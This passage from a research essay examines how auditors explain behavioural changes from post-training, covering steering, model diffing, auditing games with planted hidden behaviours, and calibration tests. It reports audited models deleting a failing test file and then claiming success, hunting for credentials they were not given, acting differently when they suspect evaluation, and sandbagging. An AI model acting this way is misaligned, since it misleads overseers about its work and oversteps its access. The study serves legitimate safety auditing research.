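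The researchers found it hard to trace these shifts to particular components. One reason was that a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during post-training, so its activity told only part of the story. Suppose a feature contributes its activity z multiplied by its effect w, and training changes these to z′ and w′. Then

w′z′ − wz = w(z′ − z) + z(w′ − w) + (w′ − w)(z′ − z)

If a feature's activity rises from 3 to 3.5 and its effect per unit of activity doubles from 1 to 2, its contribution rises from 3 to 7. Of this increase of 4, the rise in activity alone accounts for 0.5, the stronger effect alone for 3, and the combination of the two for 0.5. Adding the new activity to the old model therefore reproduces 12.5 percent of the change, while removing it from the new model reverses 25 percent. Most of the change comes from how later layers respond to the feature, so ranking features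 by growth in activity would probably miss this one.

The researchers also found no clear correlation between how strongly a feature affected behaviour in steering experiments and how much its activity had shifted. They had more success searching the training data for phrases or commands typical of a behaviour, which sometimes turned up examples that had directly reinforced it. Anthropic suggests that some of the changes may be better understood as habits learned from such examples than as effects of a general internal mechanism. This kind of explanation can help a developer fix the data, but it doesn't identify a component whose coverage could be measured.

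A related investigation looked at destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering an earlier version of Mythos Preview towards calm emotions made it more destructive, and steering it towards frustration or a careful character made it less so. But when the researchers compared Mythos Preview with its base model, the emotion directions were mostly about as active as before, while those for careful characters had become more active. The emotion directions can therefore control the behaviour without having changed much. The increased activity of the careful-character directions fits with the modest decrease in destructive actions, but the researchers didn't measure how much of the decrease it accounts for.

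Even the sign of a steering effect can mislead. In one transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for passwords and other credentials that it hadn't been given. Steering the model either away from or towards a feature for unsafe code reduced this behaviour. When steered away, the model used ordinary methods for the task, and when steered towards the feature, it recognised the danger and refused. In other settings, moderate steering increased misbehaviour and stronger steering decreased it. So strong steering can have the opposite effect from the small change that training made.

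The audit also repeated the evaluation-awareness experiment, with three directions and a set of random controls. Steering modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, mainly helping with harmful requests, and had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. The rate of misaligned behaviour remained below those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These effects were measured at a steering strength that isn't standard across audits. For Opus 4.5, the researchers steered one layer at 0.25 times the average size of its activations, while for Mythos Preview they steered every layer at a strength of 0.1.

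The researchers also ran this experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview, and much of the work on destructive actions used earlier versions too. Anthropic believes such actions were much rarer and less severe in the final version. If so, the model's behavior changed again after the researchers studied it, and an explanation of the earlier version doesn't cover that change.

### When two methods disagree

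Another case from the Mythos Preview audit shows that a feature dictionary can lack an important part of an explanation. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file and later reported success without mentioning the deletion.

Anthropic used an activation verbaliser, the half of a natural language autoencoder that describes a model's activations in words. On about 10 percent of the tokens, the descriptions mentioned a grader, including a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". The model itself never wrote about grading. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features for knowingly breaking rules were active, but the researchers found none for awareness of a grader. They trusted the verbaliser because its descriptions mentioned grading so often, and suspected that the SAE's dictionary was too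 small to have learned such a feature.

That is a reasonable guess, and if it is right, no list of changed features from that dictionary could include this awareness. But the verbaliser may have inferred the awareness from the context, since the model's instructions stated that most of its reward came from making the tests pass. Verbalisers tend to get themes right more often than details, so the general claim about grading is more likely to be right than the specific worries. The researchers didn't test whether awareness of a grader affected what the model did, so even if the descriptions are accurate, we don't know how much of the behaviour it explains.

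### How common is awareness, and how much does it matter?

Some audits give precise percentages, but these measure how often a state occurs, not how much of a change the audit explains. In the Mythos Preview audit, 7.6 percent of the model's turns showed evaluation awareness, usually without the model mentioning it. Unspoken awareness appeared in 28.7 percent of the separate conversations within the scenarios and in a majority of the full transcripts, though some of those transcripts ended with open discussion of the test. The figure therefore depends heavily on whether the analyst counts turns, conversations or transcripts. A second detection method agreed only weakly with the verbaliser about where awareness occurred.

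The same problem affects a more recent figure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports evaluation awareness in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. One model examined each transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge model then scored it from 1 to 10. Transcripts counted towards the 43 percent if they scored 6 or more, which meant that the internal evidence connected awareness to a specific choice by the audited model.

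This is closer to a causal claim, but it rests on a judge's reading rather than an experiment that removes the awareness. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The objection is right about the 43 percent figure. Awareness could shape a choice in that share of transcripts and make the model behave better in nearly all of them, or make no difference to whether it behaves badly. Anthropic does give a verbal estimate for Claude Sonnet 5, saying that evaluation awareness "has so far shown only modest behavioral effects".

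Findings about other internal states have the same gap. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that when the model takes reckless or destructive actions, it is aware that they are transgressive. The finding doesn't establish whether this awareness encourages the actions, restrains them or has no effect.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures what it calls verbalised metagaming, in which a model's written reasoning discusses how somebody will grade or reward it. This measure misses awareness that the model doesn't put in writing, which was the more common kind in Mythos Preview. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

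### What company policy asks for

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards a model needs as its abilities grow. The Opus 4.5 card described the policy as requiring an "affirmative case" for a model able to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic would have to identify the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. White-box evidence could support the case, but a developer could meet both conditions without stating how much of any change in a model it had explained.

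The policy's tests of dangerous abilities are more exact. In one trial, experts tried to write a procedure for reconstructing a virus, some of them with help from Opus 4.5. Anthropic decided beforehand that it would be an important warning if those using the model scored more than twice as high as those without it, or made fewer than 4.5 critical errors on average out of a possible 18. They scored 1.97 times as high and averaged 5.8 errors. The white-box sections of the same card contain no comparable threshold for how much of a behaviour the researchers had to explain.

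Anthropic also gives its overall judgement about misalignment in words rather than numbers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 calls the risk of catastrophic harm "low" and refers to the previous month's *Risk Report* (2026). One of the report's main claims is that severe misalignment that is both unknown and present across many situations is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the particular training used, and the alignment assessment. Each of the four is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

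Four reasons can justify a stronger conclusion than any one alone, provided that they don't all fail together. Evaluation awareness could undermine more than one of them, since the alignment assessment and experience with earlier models both depend at least partly on tests that a model might recognise. Anthropic lists the possibility that such awareness is more widespread than it believes as a limitation. How much this weakens the conclusion depends on how much of the models' good behaviour disappears when they don't suspect a test. The steering experiments have so far measured this only at chosen strengths and on particular sets of prompts.

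## Can coverage claims be tested on models whose changes are known?

An auditor's claim to have found most of what changed in a commercial model is hard to check because nobody has a full list of the changes. Researchers therefore train a known behaviour into a model, give the model to people or programs that don't know what the behaviour is, and compare the resulting explanation with the behaviour they trained in.

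These experiments can measure both recall, the share of planted changes that an auditor finds, and calibration, whether the auditor's statements about that share are right. Suppose a model has ten planted changes of equal size and an auditor finds four, so recall is 40 percent. If the auditor reports finding between 30 and 60 percent of the change, readers know that a lot is missing. If the auditor instead reports finding at least 80 percent, recall is the same but the report is misleading. Nearly all published experiments measure recall.

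### Finding a single planted change

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* covers 33 modified models. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, such as a wrong oven temperature for baking a cake. Six were trained on harmful advice, six were trained to keep a word secret in a guessing game, and one was trained on number sequences that instilled a preference for cats.

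The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 random web texts. They subtracted the original's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens. They translated the average differences into related words and used them to steer the fine-tuned model, which exaggerated the change. An agent based on GPT-5 received the results, tried up to five prompts on both models, and described the likely purpose of the fine-tuning. Another model graded the description from 1 to 5.

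The agent with the activation results scored at least 2 for 91 percent of the models. An agent with 50 prompts but no activation results did so for only 39 percent. But a score of 2 usually requires little more than identifying the general subject, such as baking. A score of 4 requires specific details, and the agent with the activation results reached it for 30 percent of the models, compared with 1 percent for the other agent. Recall could therefore be 91 or 30 percent, depending on how much of the change an answer has to get right.

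*Delta-Crosscoder* tested ten planted changes of the same four kinds. For each model, the researchers examined the three features that belonged most clearly to the fine-tuned version. They counted a success if they found a feature that affected the behaviour when they steered with it and was most active on related text. The new crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, an earlier design that reserves features for what the models share on six, and an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder on four. (For one BatchTopK setting, the paper lists five successes but gives the total as four.)

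The method found something relevant in all ten models, but that result doesn't measure how much of each shift the features account for. Steering results also varied a lot. Steering with the cake feature made even the original model endorse the false oven temperature, while steering with the feature from the cat-loving model had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. By default, the crosscoder's training text included the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor might not have, although the researchers report similar results without it.

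They also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B to check whether the method would find a difference where there was none. It didn't, and every feature had almost exactly the same length in both copies. This is an easy test, because identical models have identical activations. A copy fine-tuned on harmless text, like the medical placebo model of Ciaperoni and colleagues, would be a harder test.

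### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team hides a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. In a 2025 game organised by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. People can't play the same game again once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI investigator, which played more than 11,000 times.

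Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to have 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They made four versions of the model for each behaviour, two trained on example conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour. In each pair, one version then received milder training against confessing the behaviour and the other received stronger training. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the investigator, questioned a model and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess matched the trained behaviour.

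The investigator won 35.5 percent of its games with ordinary chat alone and 58.0 percent with the best tool. That tool used another model to write the openings of plain texts, which the audited model then continued. The continuations often revealed what the audited model had trained on. Tools that read or alter activations helped less. They raised the average win rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent for models trained on documents with the milder method, but lowered it by three or four points for models trained with the stronger method.

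Evidence from a tool didn't always lead to a correct guess. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only passes the tests. SAE features for competitive programming were active in it, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

The test allows ten guesses and does not penalise wrong ones, so it measures only recall. An investigator with one correct guess and nine false ones scores as well as an investigator that names only the correct behaviour, but an audit report listing those ten guesses would be 90 percent wrong.

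A model with many planted changes allows a more informative count. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) studied a replica of the model from the 2025 game, which holds 52 false beliefs about what AI graders prefer, such as recipes containing chocolate. They ran the replica and the same model without the planted beliefs on web text, and recorded which tokens' logits were raised most in the replica at each position. Then they listed the tokens that came up most often. The list included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "aluminum", and pointed to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

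This result comes closer than the others to measuring the share of a change explained. But it counts each belief equally, however much the belief affects the model's behaviour, and a token identifies only a belief's subject. The token "Kotlin", for example, names a programming language but doesn't reveal the planted belief that graders dislike one particular feature of it. The list of tokens also depends on the text the models are run on. Spanish text brought up colour words, which match another planted belief. Most importantly, Kocher and colleagues could calculate the figure of a third only because they knew that there were 52 beliefs. An auditor who had the same list but didn't know what had been planted could not tell whether it covered a third of the changes or nearly all of them.

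### Asking auditors how sure they are

The auditors in these studies were not asked to estimate how much of the change they had found. Two other studies required numerical answers that could be checked, but none of those answers were estimates of coverage.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models, two of which were deliberately underperforming on tests, and asked it to estimate the probability that each was doing so. The team at first gave all three of the other models more than 90 percent, and one of the two real cases only 25 percent. It did better once it could train the models, but still misjudged three of the five. Its estimates may have been inflated, because winning required giving every real case at least 90 percent. Taylor and colleagues note that ten models (including five from a practice game) and a single team are too few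 for statistical guarantees.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested calibration on a much larger scale. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers used 20 versions of each audited model, each trained to hint at one secret word without saying it, and asked the oracle for the word. With 100 prompts and three ways of asking, this gave 6,000 answers for each of four oracles. They sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and calculated

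calibration error = Σ (n_b/N) × |average confidence in bin b − share correct in bin b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number. The error is zero for a perfectly calibrated oracle.

When the oracles stated their confidence as a number, it was off by 56 to 78 percentage points. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time but answered only 22 percent of the questions correctly. Asking the same question twenty times and using the share of the most common answer as the confidence reduced the error to between 6 and 18 points at the standard setting. Five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a better setting for each oracle.

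This suggests that a few planted changes could correct an auditor's confidence, which is encouraging for coverage claims. But naming a word is much simpler than estimating how much of a change is explained. The oracles were also right 53 to 65 percent of the time when they chose from a list of the 20 possible words, compared with 22 to 43 percent when they answered in free text. Someone looking for an unknown change has neither a list of candidates nor examples with known answers. Torrielli and colleagues call this the hardest case and the most important one for auditing.

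### What one method finds and another misses

Comparing methods can reveal some of what each misses. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested two methods that need only the models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts. In one, a language model describes how each pair of answers differs, and a program groups the descriptions that recur. In the other, a separate model with an SAE reads all the answers, and the method reports the features whose frequency differs most.

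Both methods were about equally accurate overall, but they listed different changes. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, both found that the model gave harmful advice, even though it did so on only 3.4 percent of the test prompts. Only the method without an SAE found that the model invented more facts and gave much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496. The SAE method found patterns specific to finance that the other method missed, such as promoting aggressive growth strategies.

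A Gemma model was fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman, and neither method found this assumption. The model never expressed it in its answers to these prompts, so no method that reads only those answers could have found it. Both methods instead reported real side effects of the fine-tuning, such as less detailed answers.

The overlap between two methods' lists of differences gives an estimate of how many differences both missed, but the estimate is probably too low. Ecologists use the same approach with animals that they catch, mark and release. Suppose one method finds 20 real differences, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second method found half of what the first did, so if it found half of everything, there are 30 differences in all. The two lists contain 25, which leaves five undiscovered. This calculation assumes that the methods miss differences independently,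 but some differences are hard for every method to find. For example, an assumption that never shows in a model's answers would be missing from both lists and from the estimate.

A method can also find more changes by accepting more false alarms. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* measured this trade-off on synthetic activations for two imaginary models, where 102 of 2,048 concepts belonged to only one model. The dedicated feature crosscoder recovered more of the 102 than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually also mislabelled more features as exclusive. When comparing Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, the dedicated feature crosscoder found a Llama feature for American exceptionalism and several Qwen features for Chinese government narratives. The ordinary crosscoder found only one broad feature for Chinese government narratives.

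Nobody knows the full list of differences between those two models, so recall can't be calculated. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese Communist Party feature turned up in all five runs and the American feature in four of the five. This makes it unlikely that the two features are accidents of training, but all five runs could have missed the same differences. A comparison can also flag thousands of features, only a few of which may matter, so someone has to sort through them.

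Unplanned side effects can also test recall, since researchers can measure them after the auditor has made predictions. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, used a crosscoder to predict which academic subjects a model would get worse at after training on insecure code. The method identified 63 percent of the affected subjects, and 91.5 percent of its predictions were right. The second figure is hard to interpret because the paper reports that random guesses were right 100 percent of the time.

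### Do the results apply to ordinary training?

Narrow planted changes are probably much easier to find than the changes in ordinary training. When every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by favouring cakes even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tested this explanation by restoring the original model's activations along the direction of the average difference. The modified models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text.

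Mixing in other data weakens the traces. Adding even 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 documents containing false facts reduced the traces considerably, and with 40,000 web texts, no agent averaged a grade above 2. With 80,000, text steered with the average difference was hardly more similar to the fine-tuning documents than normal answers were. The traces weakened partly because the models learned less. In Llama 3.2 1B, they disappeared with only 4,000 web texts, but the model also learned the false facts less well. In the other two models, the traces faded with much less effect on how well the models learned the false facts.

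The method found few or no traces of ordinary chat training. In another experiment, the researchers compared base models with chat models that had also learned false facts, so the difference included both the chat training and the planted facts. The agent still identified the facts about as well as before. The traces mostly reflected the planted facts, although chat training had changed the models far more.

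Some methods can still detect a change when ordinary texts are mixed with the planted ones. Kocher and colleagues' list of tokens contained more relevant tokens than the activation differences did at every ratio they tried, up to two ordinary texts per planted text. But no method's recall seems to carry over reliably from one kind of training to another. AuditBench used the same 14 behaviours, investigator and tools on differently trained models. The average success rate across tools was 51.3 percent for models trained on documents with the milder method against confession, and 22.2 percent for models trained on conversations with the stronger one. For the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

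Ordinary post-training changes tone, refusals, factual habits and much else at once. An auditor who has practised on models with narrow changes is used to finding one strong signal that explains most of the change. On a model that has had ordinary post-training, they would probably find the strongest signal and overestimate how much of the change it explains.

### A calibration test with 20 models

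Researchers could test coverage claims directly with the methods they already have:

1. A training team plants changes in 20 models. It varies the behaviour, the size of the shift, the training method and the amount of ordinary text mixed in.
2. Before the audit, the team fixes how to measure each behaviour and how to exchange values between the two versions.
3. An auditing team receives both versions of each model and the size of the shift, but not the training data. It names the components it thinks are responsible and gives a 90 percent interval for their coverage, such as 45 to 70 percent.
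4. The training team exchanges the values of those components on thousands of new prompts, enough to make the sampling error small, and calculates the actual coverage.
5. It counts how many of the 20 intervals contain the actual figure.

In a harder version, each model would have several planted changes and the auditors would not know what any of them were. They would also estimate what share of the changes they had found.

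If the intervals are calibrated, about 18 of the 20 should contain the actual figure. The table shows how likely various results are for auditors whose "90 percent" intervals contain it 90, 75 or 50 percent of the time.

| Intervals that contain the actual figure | Really right 90% of the time | Really right 75% of the time | Really right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | 68% | 9% | 0.02% |
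| 16 or 17 | 28% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 15 or fewer | 4% | 59% | 99% |

A score of 15 or fewer out of 20 would be good evidence that the auditor is overconfident. Testing 20 models is enough to detect an auditor who is right half of the time, but one who is right 75 percent of the time would still score 16 or more in 41 percent of tests. Even a score of 18 out of 20, or 90 percent, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 68 to 99 percent. A score of 180 out of 200 would narrow that range to 85 to 94 percent.

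These calculations assume that the auditor's errors on different models are independent. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, so an auditor who misjudges one behaviour is likely to misjudge it in all four models that have it. A set of 20 more varied models could therefore be more informative.

A count alone is also easy to cheat. An auditor could give an interval of 0 to 100 percent for 18 models and an absurd one for the other two, and would probably score close to 18 without having learned anything. Statisticians prevent this with a score that also penalises width:

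score = width of the interval + 20 × distance from the interval to the actual figure

The score is the width of the auditor's interval plus 20 times the distance from the interval to the actual coverage, and lower scores are better. The distance is zero if the interval contains the actual coverage. The multiplier is 20 because a 90 percent interval allows a 10 percent chance of a miss, and 2 divided by 10 percent is 20. If the auditor says 50 to 70 percent and the actual coverage is 65, the score is 20. If the actual coverage is 75, the score is 20 + 20 × 5 = 120. An interval of 0 to 100 scores 100 in both cases. Auditors get the best average score by giving the interval they actually believe, whereas the rules of Taylor and colleagues' game encouraged exaggeration.

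### When the mechanism is unknown

Researchers who plant a change know the training data and usually the behaviour, but they don't know how the model produces it. Betley and colleagues had all the insecure code they trained the model on, but the wider misalignment it caused still surprised them. Having the data also didn't reveal the mechanism, which researchers have spent years studying.

The "actual coverage" in the test is therefore the result of another patching experiment. The test can show whether auditors allow enough for sampling error, features they picked by luck, and prompts they didn't see, but not whether patching measured the right thing. An auditor could probably be right every time by naming a whole late layer and predicting coverage of 95 to 105 percent.

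Miller and colleagues' compiled transformers avoid this problem, but they are tiny. For larger models, researchers could freeze the weights and train a single vector, which the model adds to its activations at one layer. They would then know exactly where the change begins, and removing the vector would undo all of it. They still wouldn't know how the later layers turn the vector into behaviour. Success on such models also wouldn't show that an auditor can judge coverage when training has altered weights in every layer.
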